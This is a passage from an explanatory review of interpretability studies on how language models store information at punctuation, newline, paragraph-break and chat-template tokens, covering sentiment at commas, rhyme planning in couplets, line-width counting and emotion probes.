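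*Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) describes a task vector roughly as an abstract rule. It builds such vectors by averaging over the arrow tokens of many prompts for the same task, which should remove most of what is specific to any one example. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) makes a more modest conjecture, that a task vector is a weighted sum of the preceding examples and so would work like one blended example. The same paper found that task vectors form in simplified "linear" transformers without improving their answers to complete prompts. They became useful when training randomly dropped tokens, because the separator then held a spare copy of information that might be missing elsewhere. If summaries in large models are also partly spare copies, removing one might do little damage even though the model can read it.

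### Sentiment at commas

Labels and arrows come from artificial formats, whereas commas and full stops are common in ordinary prose. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found a direction in the residual stream that separates positive from negative words, and traced how models use it.

When the smallest GPT-2 processes prompts like "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is", some attention heads at the last token read "incredible" and "enjoyed" directly. Other heads first copy the sentiment to the second "movie", and heads at the last token also read it from there.

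A harder task needed a larger model, Pythia 2.8B. Each prompt described two people's attitudes to parties, said that they had been invited to a gala, and ended with something like "John feels very". The model had to favour "excited" or "nervous" depending on John's attitude. The most important attention heads attended mainly to the comma after "John hates parties" and less to the words in that phrase. They wrote to the repeated "John" and to "feels" near the end, and later heads carried the information from those tokens to the final position. Information about John's attitude could therefore pass through the comma and then through one of these later tokens before it reached the final position.

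Tigges and colleagues then measured how much each position mattered by swapping in values from stories with the opposite attitudes. They held the attention weights fixed so that later tokens would read from the same positions as before. Swapping the phrases and their commas together reduced the gap between the scores of the right and wrong answers by 75%. Swapping only the words reduced it by 38%, and only the commas by 37%. In this task, the commas therefore mattered about as much as the words in the phrases before them.

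The share also depended on distance. In another version, each phrase stating an attitude ended in a full stop, followed by irrelevant sentences about hats. With no added text, swapping the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of swapping the phrases before them. The ratio rose to 0.63 with 10 added tokens, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22. Tigges and colleagues suggest that such summaries might matter even more in long documents, but 22 tokens is a very short distance to extrapolate from.

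They also tested real film reviews, using only those that contained a comma and that Pythia 2.8B classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing the sentiment direction from every token in every layer lowered accuracy to 62%, while removing it from the commas alone lowered accuracy to 82%. Random guessing would score 50%, so these are losses of 76% and 36% of the above-chance accuracy. By this measure, removing the direction from commas alone had nearly half the effect of removing it from every token.

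Commas account for a smaller share of the effect on another measure from the same experiment, the gap between the two labels' scores. Removing the sentiment direction from every token shrank this gap by 71%, while removing it only at commas shrank it by 18%, about a quarter as much. Accuracy changes only when an answer flips, so it depends heavily on reviews near the borderline. Removing random directions from all tokens changed almost nothing, which confirms that the sentiment direction matters but not that commas matter more than other tokens. Showing that would require removing the sentiment direction from an equal number of ordinary words.

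Replacing each comma's entire vector with an average comma vector lowered accuracy by 19 points, almost the same as removing only the sentiment direction. For this task, most of the information the model used from the commas seems to be sentiment.

### Reconstructing a passage from one token

A comma might hold more than sentiment. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, measured how much of the whole preceding text they could recover from a single position. Their method collects the vectors at token $i$ from all layers, $h_i^1$ to $h_i^L$, and combines them into one vector $e_i$ with a small trained network. A trainable copy of the original language model then tries to write out the earlier text from $e_i$. The score is

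$$C_i = -\log P(w_1, \dots, w_{i-1} \mid e_i)$$

where $w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}$ are the tokens before position $i$. A low score means that the decoder gives the true text a high probability.

On fragments of Wikipedia articles, determiners (words such as "the" and "this") and punctuation had the best scores, and nouns had some of the worst. The pattern held in models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families. Razzhigaev and colleagues suggest that models may use these apparently minor tokens to collect memory or overall meaning.

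Tokens such as "the" and the full stop may contain a lot of context simply because predicting the next token requires it, as in the breadcrumbs account. After "the", the next word could be almost any noun, so the prediction depends on what the passage is about. After a full stop, the model has to predict how a new sentence will begin. The vector at a noun also has to represent the noun itself, which may leave less room for the text before it.

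The score shows that earlier text can be decoded, but not that later tokens use it. The decoder is a full language model, so it can use what it learned in its own training to complete a passage from partial clues. It also combines vectors from every layer, which no attention head can do.

### What happens when the small words disappear

Razzhigaev and colleagues tested whether these tokens matter by deleting them from the input of four models. They measured accuracy on two benchmarks: MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and BABILong, which scatters the relevant facts through up to 4,000 tokens of distracting text. "Stop words" are common function words such as "the", "and" and "in". In a final condition, OpenAI's GPT-4o removed only the stop words and punctuation that it classified as unnecessary to the meaning. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

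| Benchmark and model | Full text | No punctuation | No articles | No stop words | Neither stop words nor punctuation | GPT-4o's selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Llama 3.2 3B | 39.8 | 39.1 | 38.6 | 34.7 | 34.2 | 37.7 |
| MMLU, Mistral 7B | 42.3 | 41.1 | 41.3 | 35.9 | 35.0 | 39.2 |
| MMLU, Llama 3 8B | 43.0 | 41.9 | 41.5 | 36.5 | 35.1 | 40.3 |
| MMLU, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 36.2 | 34.8 | 35.6 | 33.2 | 32.2 | 34.6 |
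| BABILong, Llama 3.2 3B | 42.0 | 37.7 | 38.6 | 33.4 | 32.2 | 38.7 |
| BABILong, Mistral 7B | 37.3 | 32.2 | 36.8 | 32.4 | 31.4 | 31.2 |
| BABILong, Llama 3 8B | 38.8 | 35.9 | 38.9 | 33.1 | 30.7 | 36.0 |
| BABILong, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 36.6 | 33.3 | 34.8 | 32.6 | 32.2 | 30.8 |

Accuracy fell in 39 of the 40 comparisons. Removing punctuation lowered it by about 1 point on MMLU and 3 to 5 points on BABILong. The larger drop on BABILong's long inputs is consistent with punctuation helping models keep track of distant text.

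But deleting tokens does much more than remove places to store information. Passages without full stops or function words are unlike the punctuated, grammatical text these models were trained on. Sentences run together, every later token shifts to an earlier position, and removing words like "in" and "on" loses some of the meaning. So a model could do worse on such text even if it stored no summaries at commas.

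Some results also fit poorly with the idea that these tokens store information. Determiners were among the best tokens for reconstruction, and articles are the most common determiners, but deleting the articles from BABILong lowered Mistral's score by only half a point and didn't change Llama 3 8B's. On the same benchmark, Mistral and Qwen did slightly worse with GPT-4o's cautious deletions than when a simple rule removed every stop word and punctuation mark. If scores fell mainly because the deleted tokens had stored information, deleting more of them should have lowered scores further. GPT-4o's irregular editing may have confused the models, or the differences may be noise.

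A cleaner test leaves the text alone and changes the vectors at the punctuation marks.

### Three models and their full stops

In *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on the smallest GPT-2, a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek coding model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The models had to answer short logic problems with "true", "false" or "unknown". A typical problem was "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?"

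They tested whether punctuation was necessary and whether it was sufficient at each layer. To test necessity, they set the vectors at the full stops and question mark to zero and checked whether accuracy collapsed. To test sufficiency, they zeroed all the other vectors instead and checked whether accuracy held up. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of DeepSeek's 24, and none of Gemma's.

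The GPT-2 result depends heavily on the question mark, so the gap between these counts may not reflect a sharp difference in how much the models rely on punctuation. The five layers counted for GPT-2 are its last five, and when Chauhan and colleagues tested each mark separately, the question mark alone was necessary and sufficient in all five. Their prompts end with the question, so the question mark appears to be the final token. Any model has to bring its answer to the final position by the upper layers. Zeroing that position would therefore destroy the answer, and keeping only that position would preserve it, even if the model never used punctuation to summarise anything.

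In DeepSeek's last layer, punctuation was sufficient but not necessary, which is puzzling for a related reason. Zeroing the punctuation marks should remove the answer if it comes from one of them, and keeping only the marks should remove it if it comes from some other token. The counts for the three models may therefore not measure quite the same thing.

The full stops in GPT-2 are more relevant to summarising. They were necessary in layers 0 to 4, but not sufficient there. This fits a model that uses them to gather each sentence early on, but it also fits one that needs them just to tell where sentences end. (A vector of zeros is also nothing like what the next layer normally receives, so some of the damage may come from the intervention itself.)

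The second kind of test, an interchange intervention, is a form of activation patching that replaces a vector with one from another text instead of with zeros. Suppose the original text begins "Dave is nice." and a second text begins "Ben is purple." Chauhan and colleagues copied the vector at the second text's first full stop to the first full stop of the original, then asked "Is Ben purple?" If the model answers as though the original text had included "Ben is purple.", the copied vector must have contained that sentence in a form the model could use.

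In DeepSeek, this succeeded just over 20% of the time in the earliest layers, jumped to about 60% at layer 4, and fell back to 20%. GPT-2 also peaked at layer 4. In both models, replacing the words of the sentence worked well in the earliest layers but became much less effective around the layer where the full stop peaked. This timing suggests that the sentence's content moved from its words to the full stop in the first few layers, and it is the study's best evidence for a summary at punctuation. Zeroing the punctuation at layer 4 did not ruin DeepSeek's answers, but inserting a full stop from another text could change many of them. DeepSeek may keep a usable summary there along with other copies of the same information. Tests of necessity, such as zeroing, miss a summary when the model can rely on other copies.

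Replacing the full stop had little effect on Gemma. Replacing the words of the first sentence had an effect in early layers but much less in later ones, so information about the sentence must have reached later tokens without going through the full stop, perhaps directly from the words.

Another of the study's results shows that the success rates need a baseline. In rules such as "All blue things are nice", replacing the vector at "nice" with one for "great" produced the expected answer at least 40% of the time in every layer. Chauhan and colleagues conclude that the models keep returning to the word throughout the network. But for GPT-2 the test includes the top layer, and nothing after that layer can read the vector at "nice", so a 40% success rate there must come from answers that would have matched without the replacement. Likewise, DeepSeek's 20% is probably close to what it would score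 with no intervention, which makes the jump to 60% more meaningful.

### Why might the models differ?

Chauhan and colleagues offer several explanations, which they call speculative. One is the context window, the maximum length of text that a model can process. They suggest that models with short windows rely more on compression, and rank GPT-2 as having the shortest window, then DeepSeek, then Gemma. Their own comparison of the models gives a different order: about 1,000 tokens for GPT-2, 8,000 for Gemma and 16,000 for DeepSeek. On those figures, DeepSeek should depend on punctuation least, and it depended on it more than Gemma did. Tigges and colleagues expected almost the opposite effect, with summaries becoming more important as models handle longer texts. (The two ideas could both be right, since one concerns the maximum length a model allows and the other the distance in a particular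 prompt.)

The order of the results matches model size, with 124 million parameters in GPT-2, 1.3 billion in DeepSeek and 2 billion in Gemma. But Pythia 2.8B is larger than all three, and it used commas heavily in the party stories. Chauhan and colleagues also mention that Gemma is distilled, meaning it learned partly by imitating a larger model. With only one distilled model in the comparison, the effect of distillation can't be separated from the effects of Gemma's other features. The three models also differ in how they encode position and in their training text.

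Fine-tuning may matter more than any of these. The original models performed close to chance on the logic problems, so Chauhan and colleagues first trained each of them on the task, to an accuracy of 93–96%. They updated every weight in GPT-2, but for the other two models they used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. GPT-2 therefore had far more freedom to develop a new strategy, and using the full stops was an obvious one, because every sentence in the training data was a short fact or rule that ended in a full stop. GPT-2 also relied on punctuation more than the other two models did. Repeating the tests with GPT-2 trained using LoRA, or with all of Gemma's weights trained, could separate the effect of the fine-tuning method from other differences between the models.

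For the same reason, the study can't show whether GPT-2 used its full stops this way before the extra training. Tigges et al. and Hendel et al. studied pretrained models without training them further, so their evidence about ordinary models is more direct, although it covers simpler tasks.

### Models trained to compress text

In 2023, Guanghui Qin and Benjamin Van Durme introduced Nugget, a system that selects some of a passage's tokens and passes only the vectors at those tokens to a decoder. The decoder has to reproduce or translate the passage, so training pushes the content of the whole text into those vectors. Nugget often selected punctuation and conjunctions, which stand at the edges of clauses. However, its encoder has no causal mask, so the vector at a comma can also hold information about the text after it.

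AnLLM, which Jianhui Pang and colleagues presented in 2024, applies the idea to a left-to-right model. They further trained a Llama 2 model with a stricter attention mask. Each token can attend to earlier tokens in its own segment, but in previous segments it can attend only to the anchor token at the end, which may be a punctuation mark or a special added token. After processing a segment, the model needs to keep only the anchor's keys and values, which saves a great deal of memory.

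SepLLM, by Guoxuan Chen and colleagues, similarly lets each token attend only to the first few tokens of the text, its nearest neighbours, and the separators in between, such as commas and full stops. Part of the motivation was that separators receive a lot of attention in ordinary models. This is weak evidence that separators store information, since punctuation can also act as an attention sink.

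All three systems work well enough to show that a transformer can store a segment of text in one or a few vectors and use them later. But their designs block other routes for that information. If later tokens can read only the full stop of an earlier sentence, the model has to learn to store whatever they need there. In an ordinary model, later tokens can also read the words themselves. Pythia relied on this in the party stories, where the words before each comma mattered as much as the comma.

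SepLLM can also run on an existing model with no further training, which is closer to a test of what ordinary models do. But the model still has full access to nearby text, so good performance might mean that the task seldom required the distant words. A more informative comparison would keep the same number of ordinary words in place of the separators, as Wang and colleagues did with their label words. In their test on GPT-J, the best random set of words scored within about three points of the label words.

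## Newline tokens and plans for the next line

A newline comes between the line a model has just read and the line it is about to write. Its vector could summarize the finished line, as the vector of a comma or full stop can summarize a clause, or it could hold information about the words to come. Rhyming couplets are a convenient test because the first line's last word restricts the second line's last word, which models typically produce about eight tokens after the newline. Researchers can change the newline's vector and see whether the rhyme changes.

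### Candidate rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had expected it to choose a rhyme only at the end of the second line. To trace the choice, they trained another network to imitate Haiku's feed-forward layers with sparse features, then worked backwards from "rabbit" to the features that had made it likely. An important group of these was active at the newline, before Haiku had written any of the second line. There, features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit".

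Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the newline produced lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". Injecting a "green" feature from another poem could make the line end in "green", which doesn't rhyme with "it". In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in the injected word 70% of the time.

The rest of the line often changed too. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," Haiku normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) use the term *forward planning* when a representation inside the model causes it to produce a particular word or concept later on. They use *backward planning* when the same representation also changes the words in between so that they lead up to that word or concept.

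When the Anthropic team repeated the intervention at other positions, only the newline had any effect on the final word. But the features they changed stood for whole planned words, so Haiku might still read the rhyming sound directly from "it" by another route. They also found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined. (Their tool may have missed some, or Haiku may not always plan.)

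### Steering 23 open models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, used a method that needs much less compute and works on any model with downloadable weights. They tested 23 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, including base models and versions trained to follow instructions. They collected 105 first lines for each of ten rhyme families, such as "-ing" and "-ight", and used 85 for computing steering vectors and 20 for testing.

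To steer from rhyme family $A$ to family $B$, they took the difference between two averages:

$$s_{A \to B}^{(l,i)} = m\left(\bar{x}_B^{(l,i)} - \bar{x}_A^{(l,i)}\right), \qquad m = 1.5$$

Here $\bar{x}_A^{(l,i)}$ is the average vector in layer $l$ at position $i$ over the training lines that end in family $A$, where $i$ is either the last word of the first line or the newline after it. They added $s$ to the residual stream only at that position and layer, then let the model write the second line. A multiplier slightly above 1 gave more consistent results, probably because it made up for errors in the estimated direction.

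Steering at the last word worked in every model, usually in the lower layers. It made most models produce the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed correctly. Steering at the newline had a strong effect only in some middle layers of Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, and was slightly less effective there than steering at the last word.

One sparse autoencoder feature in Gemma 2 9B shows the same pattern. It is active on words that rhyme with "night" and on the newline after a first line that ends in such a word, but not on the newline after the second line, when no rhyme is pending. Maar and colleagues found a similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B, which they could not steer at the newline. That feature responds to the rhyming words, but at the newline it is no more active than on words with a different rhyme.

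Maar and colleagues also looked for the attention heads that carry rhyme information forward in Gemma 2 9B. In one couplet, the first line was "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick". Without steering, the second line began "And stood for years, enduring" and ended with "every trick". Steering the newline towards "-ain" made "sun and rain" the favoured ending. They then removed the steering vector but gave two heads, in layers 30 and 31, the outputs they had produced under steering. This recovered 89% of the steering's effect on the gap in score between the first tokens of the two endings. Across four such couplets, the figure ranged from 59% to 93%.

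Both heads attend to the last word as well as the newline, which may explain why newline steering is a little weaker. When only the newline changes, the heads still copy the original rhyme from the last word. They attend to both positions throughout the second line but affect the predictions mainly towards its end.

### How the rhyme reaches the newline in Gemma 3 27B

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared what probes can read at the newline with what the model uses there. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters.

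Each model completed 1,200 couplets, and Ma and Rui trained linear probes at each layer and several positions to predict the rhyming word the model would write. In the largest model of each family, probes did much better at the newline than at the first token of the second line. This gap grew with model size in all three families. In Gemma 3, it rose from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter model. In Qwen3 and Llama 3 models of up to 8 billion parameters, the gap was too small to distinguish from zero. As a control, they trained probes on ordinary text to predict the token eight places ahead, and these did no better than guessing from word frequency.

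Next they used activation patching on pairs of prompts. In one pair, the first lines were "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and "She felt a sudden sense of fear,". They patched vectors from the "fear" prompt into the "fright" prompt, one position at a time, and counted how many completions now rhymed with "fear". One successful patch produced "and hoped that someone would appear".

In Gemma 3 27B, patching the last word worked well in the early layers, but its effect dropped sharply around layer 30 of 62. Patching the newline became effective at about the same depth and worked best at layer 33, where 63% of completions used the new rhyme. Ma and Rui call this crossover a *handoff*.

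The crossover happens because attention heads copy the rhyme from the last word to the newline partway through the model. Before these heads run, patching the last word also changes what the newline will receive. Patching the newline this early does little, because the heads then write the original rhyme into it. After they run, the newline has its own copy, so patching the last word no longer changes that copy, while patching the newline affects every later token that attends to it.

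The estimate of 63% comes from five pairs of prompts with 20 completions each, and the rate for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. The same crossover appeared in a cross-check that used steering vectors on far more prompts. Steering at the newline in layers 30 to 40 produced the new rhyme 85–95% of the time. Steering at the comma before the newline had almost no effect at any layer, although the comma is also at the end of the line.

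Ma and Rui then looked for the heads that copy the rhyme. They ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly each attends from the newline to the last word. The top three, two in layer 28 and one in layer 30, put 95–99% of their attention there. Replacing the outputs of up to three of the top-ranked heads barely changed the rhyme, but replacing five changed it 46% of the time. With fewer replacements, the remaining heads probably still supply enough of the original rhyme to preserve it.

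Each head's output can also include information from other tokens, so they used a stricter test with two stages:

1. They ran the "fright" prompt with only the last word's vector replaced by the one from "fear", and saved what each head then wrote at the newline.
2. They ran the "fright" prompt again with no change to the last word, and inserted the saved outputs of the selected heads at the newline.

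Any effect in the second run must have travelled from the last word through those heads to the newline. With the top five heads, 57% of completions took the new rhyme, about 90% of the rate with the best whole-vector patch. Randomly chosen heads had no effect, and neither did feed-forward outputs at the newline. Adding lower-ranked heads weakened the effect, and with 15 heads, 32% of completions took the new rhyme.

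The other models apparently never pass the rhyme through the newline. When Ma and Rui patched every layer of the newline at once, 67% of completions in Gemma 3 27B took the new rhyme, compared with 7% or fewer in each of the other 13 models. Patching every layer at the last word instead produced the new rhyme 76% of the time in Qwen3 32B and 75% in Llama 3.1 70B. So although the rhyme is decodable at the newline in both of these models, the copy there has almost no influence on the rhyme they write.

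Ma and Rui note that patching can't show whether Gemma 3 27B reads the newline in a normal run, because the inserted vector might have effects that the original would not. Maar and colleagues instead blocked the same model's attention to the last word, the newline or both. The model could still rhyme well when only one was blocked, but failed when both were. When the last word was blocked, the newline itself must still have had access to it, since the model would otherwise have had no source for the rhyme. The newline's natural contents are therefore enough for a rhyme when the second line can't access the last word. The last word is also enough without the newline, so the newline is an additional source for the rhyme rather than a replacement.

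### Which models use the newline?

Ma and Rui write that only Gemma 3 27B causally relies on the newline, but they tested no Gemma 2 or Claude models.

| Study | Models | Intervention | Models in which changing the newline changed the rhyme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Suppressing or injecting features | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 from Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3, 1B–32B | Steering | Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 3 27B |
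| Ma and Rui | 14 from Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3, 0.6B–70B | Patching, with steering as a check on the largest three | Gemma 3 27B |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Five from Qwen3, 0.6B–14B | Changing rhyme features at the end of the first line | Newline not tested separately from the last word |

Three models in these studies clearly use the newline token. Size alone can't explain which models do, since Gemma 2 9B is far smaller than Llama 3.1 70B.

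The tokenizer is another possible cause, but something else about the training or architecture must also matter, and none of the studies identifies it. Qwen3 and Llama 3 treat a comma followed by a newline as one token, while Gemma keeps them separate. A combined token might have to represent the comma's role as well, leaving less room for the rhyme. But the lines that Maar and colleagues quote as prompts end without a comma, so the newline wouldn't be merged with one, and newline steering still had little effect in the Qwen and Llama models. The smaller Gemma 3 models also have separate tokens, yet their output didn't depend on the newline in Ma and Rui's patching tests.

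### A plan, or a remembered rhyme?

A model can use the last word of the first line to find a rhyme without planning ahead. It could write most of the second line without regard to the rhyme, then look back at the first line for the sound to match when it needs a final word. Steering the first line's last word towards "-ight" would change the rhyme in this case too, because it has much the same effect as changing that word in the prompt.

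Hanna and Ameisen found something similar in the larger Qwen3 models they studied. Partway through the second line, features that mark the approaching end of a line of poetry become active. These cause attention heads to attend to the end of the first line and copy the rhyme's sound from there. The sound features stay active until the model writes a word that fits.

Evidence of backward planning would count against the objection. Maar and colleagues took second lines that a model had written, removed the first line and the final word, and asked the model to complete the fragment. For example, they tested whether a model given "And stood for years, enduring every" would still write "trick" or another word that rhymes with "brick". In all 23 models, the new word belonged to the original rhyme family more often than chance would predict. Lines written under steering led to the rhyme targeted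 by the steering about as reliably as normal lines led to theirs. The words before the rhyme therefore help to set it up.

Hanna and Ameisen reached a more negative conclusion about Qwen3. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for the original rhyme and boosted those for a different one. In the larger models, about 40% of the resulting lines rhymed with the new sound, which counts as forward planning in their sense. Then they removed the last word and let the model choose it again with the steering still on. The model was no more likely to produce the new rhyme after the line it had written under steering than after its original line, so the steered wording did not seem to prepare for the new rhyme.

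The two results conflict less than they appear to. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the steering still supplies the new rhyme, which could hide a small contribution from the wording. Maar and colleagues remove both the first line and the steering, so their test measures only the wording's contribution. It can detect weak preparation, including a common phrase that begins a word or two before the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen found occasional features of this kind in Qwen3 14B, such as one that promotes "night" shortly before the model writes "in the night".

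A copy of the rhyme at the newline also doesn't show whether the model builds the next line around it, because the copy may contain only the sound. Maar and colleagues tried to steer the newline towards a particular word, "night" or "light", after a first line ending in "tight". This changed the chosen word's probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. Steering towards a whole rhyme family had a larger effect. Ma and Rui's prompts also seem to include the first few words of the second line, which leaves less of the line free to change. Ma and Rui's results show where the model gets the rhyme, but give little evidence of whether it builds the line around it.

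The evidence for a plan is strongest in Haiku, because the prompt contains neither "rabbit" nor "habit" and suppressing one of them changes the wording that leads up to the rhyme. In the two Gemma models, the evidence at the newline is mostly for a rhyming sound, with some sign of specific words in the larger model. For Qwen3 and Llama 3, a remembered sound and some preparation close to the rhyme would explain most of the results.

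Models can plan a word without using a newline. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the right continuation is "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", a model has to account for a noun it hasn't written yet. The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" correctly over 80% of the time, while the 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter models always chose "a". At the final "is", features for "accountant" were active. Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five often corrected models that had failed. In these examples, the plan reaches only a couple of tokens ahead, and the model keeps it at the position that produces the next token.

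### Line width and character count

Newlines can also hold measurements. Much of the text that language models learn from, such as old emails and source code, has lines of limited width. To reproduce it, a model must predict a newline when the next word won't fit, although its input is only tokens, not an image of the page. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published in October 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

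In one of their prompts, lines hold up to 50 characters, and the current line has reached 42 with the word "called". The next word, "aluminum", needs ten more once the space and full stop are included, so Haiku predicts a newline. If the next word is "tin", it fits, and Haiku writes it. The calculation requires two numbers, and Haiku keeps them at different positions:

- **Line width** is represented only at newline tokens, each of which encodes the length of the line it ends.
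- **Character count** is represented at every token in the current line, as the number of characters since the last newline.

Certain attention heads compare the character count at the current token with the line width represented at the earlier newline, using the count to form the query and the width to form the key. Their matrices rotate the two representations so that a count of $i$ matches a width slightly greater than $i$. The head therefore attends strongly to the newline when the line is nearly full. Each head responds most strongly at a different distance from the edge, so together they give an estimate of the characters remaining. Later layers compare this estimate with the length of the likely next word.

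A linear probe already accounted for 98.5% of the variance in the character count after layer 1. Gurnee and colleagues also altered the count at the last two tokens of the "aluminum" prompt by editing six dimensions of the vectors there, and this could change whether Haiku broke the line. Removing those dimensions harmed predictions mainly where the next token was a newline, which suggests that they affect little besides line breaks.

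To compute the count, heads in the first layer use the last newline as a reference point. For the first few tokens of a line, a head attends almost entirely to the newline. Later in the line, it spreads its attention over recent tokens. So the amount of attention on the newline shows roughly how far into the line the model is, and the lengths of the recent tokens refine the estimate.

If this account is right, drawing these heads' attention away from the newline should disrupt the calculation. In records of code changes, a pair of at signs ("@@") can mark where to start counting, and some of the heads attend to it. Gurnee and colleagues inserted this pair into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the length of the line. The heads then attended to the at signs as well as the newline, and the insertion disrupted Haiku's prediction of a line break. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried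 had only a moderate effect, and pairs that drew more attention away from the newline tended to disrupt the prediction more.

Before examining sparse features, the team tried probes and patching and made little progress. They were probing for a mixture of the line width and the current position, and didn't expect the width to be stored only at newlines. A probe trained on word tokens could have missed the width and given the false impression that Haiku doesn't represent it.

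Later work suggests that this mechanism may not carry over unchanged to other models. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* compared line-breaking across open models and found that size alone does not determine how well they do. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, by Bassi and Tomar, looked for similar representations of quantities such as indentation and bracket depth in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3 4B. Clean, curve-like representations appeared when the model could compute the quantity from token identities, but not when it had to combine information across positions. The rotation by attention heads was 4 to 10 times stronger in Qwen3 4B than in the Gemma 2 models.

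### Paragraph breaks

A blank line between paragraphs often marks a change of subject, so its token is another natural place to look for information about upcoming text. Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (*ParaScopes*, 2025) tested how much of the next paragraph they could recover from the vectors at that token in Llama 3.2 3B.

One method transplants the token's vectors from every layer into an otherwise empty prompt, at the position of another paragraph break, and lets the model write. The other trains a linear map from those vectors to the code of a separate text-compression model, which decodes it into a paragraph. Pochinkov and colleagues scored each result by its similarity to the paragraph Llama had written in the original text. The transplant scored 0.43 and the trained map 0.55, compared with 0.20 for text generated from an empty prompt. Giving the model the first five tokens of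 the real paragraph scored 0.50, so the break held roughly as much information about the paragraph as those five tokens. Regenerating the paragraph with the full context scored 0.82.

The trained map recovered the subject better, but the transplant sometimes recovered more detail. A similar map, used to predict an outline of the whole reply from the newline after the prompt, usually recovered little beyond the general subject.

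To find where this information appears, Pochinkov and colleagues used the transplant on Gemma 2 9B at tokens around the break between two paragraphs on unrelated topics. (Llama merges a full stop and the following paragraph break into one token, so they couldn't separate the effects of the two in that model.) Averaged over 20 pairs of topics, similarity to the second paragraph was 0.12 just before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 just after it. They conclude that Gemma mostly deals with one paragraph at a time and forms its plan for the next one when it reaches the break.

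However, the low score before the break may be partly due to the method. If the transplanted vectors come from the middle of a sentence, the model will tend to continue that sentence, even if the vectors also contain information about the next topic. The high score after the break is less surprising because the model has already begun the new paragraph, whose opening words can reveal the topic.

These experiments don't show that the model relies on the break either. In the prompt given for a related experiment on layers, the user names both topics in advance, so later tokens could read the second topic directly from the request. When Pochinkov and colleagues tested whether the paragraph break causes a plan to form, they found evidence for this in some cases but not in general. In Ma and Rui's tests with couplets, a Llama 3 model of the same size used the last word of the first line to choose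 its rhyme, and patching the newline at every layer never changed the result.

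## Role markers and the last tokens of a chat prompt

A chat prompt ends with template tokens that neither speaker wrote, such as the five between the user's question mark and the reply in the Space Needle example. Anthropic's researchers label the turns in conversations with Claude "Human:" and "Assistant:", so the last token before the reply is a colon.

These tokens are a natural place to prepare a reply, for much the same reasons that a comma is a natural place to summarise a clause. They come after the whole request, so the causal mask lets them attend to all of it. They appear in every conversation, so the same attention heads can write to them and read from them whatever the topic. A colon or a newline also has little meaning of its own, which leaves more room in the vector for other information.

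The last of these tokens must at least receive the information the model needs to produce the reply's first token. Experiments need to test whether the vector there also contains information about the rest of the reply, as the vector at the newline does when some models write couplets, and whether the model uses it at later tokens.

Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, examined sparse autoencoder features at all five template tokens in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 chat model. They compared the model's default replies with role-play (as a teacher or a dog, for example) and with story-writing. They kept only features that distinguished these settings and had a consistent effect when used for steering. At the final newline, 18 features met both criteria at layer 9, 83 at layer 17 and 90 at layer 22. Since the newline is the same token in every setting, the differences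 must come from earlier text. Because the steering was applied at every token, it shows what these features can do but doesn't establish that the model uses them at the newline.

The information can extend well beyond the first word. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) used probes to predict properties of a whole reply, such as which animal a story would feature. Probe accuracy was high at the start of the reply, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. Later tokens can still read the earlier positions, so the dip doesn't mean the model lost the information.

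### Emotion at the colon

In April 2026, Anthropic published a study of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that measured many of its results at the colon after "Assistant". Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had the model write stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions, with 12 stories for each of 100 topics. They averaged the residual stream over each story from the 50th token onwards, and then over all the stories for an emotion $e$, to get $\bar{h}_e$. The emotion's vector is the difference from the average over all emotions:

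$$v_e = \bar{h}_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'} \bar{h}_{e'}$$

Sofroniew and colleagues also removed the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral text, enough of them to account for half of its variance. The probe value for an emotion is how far the vector at a position extends along $v_e$. Most of the results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. A high value for "afraid" means that the concept of fear is active in the computation, but they do not claim that the model feels anything.

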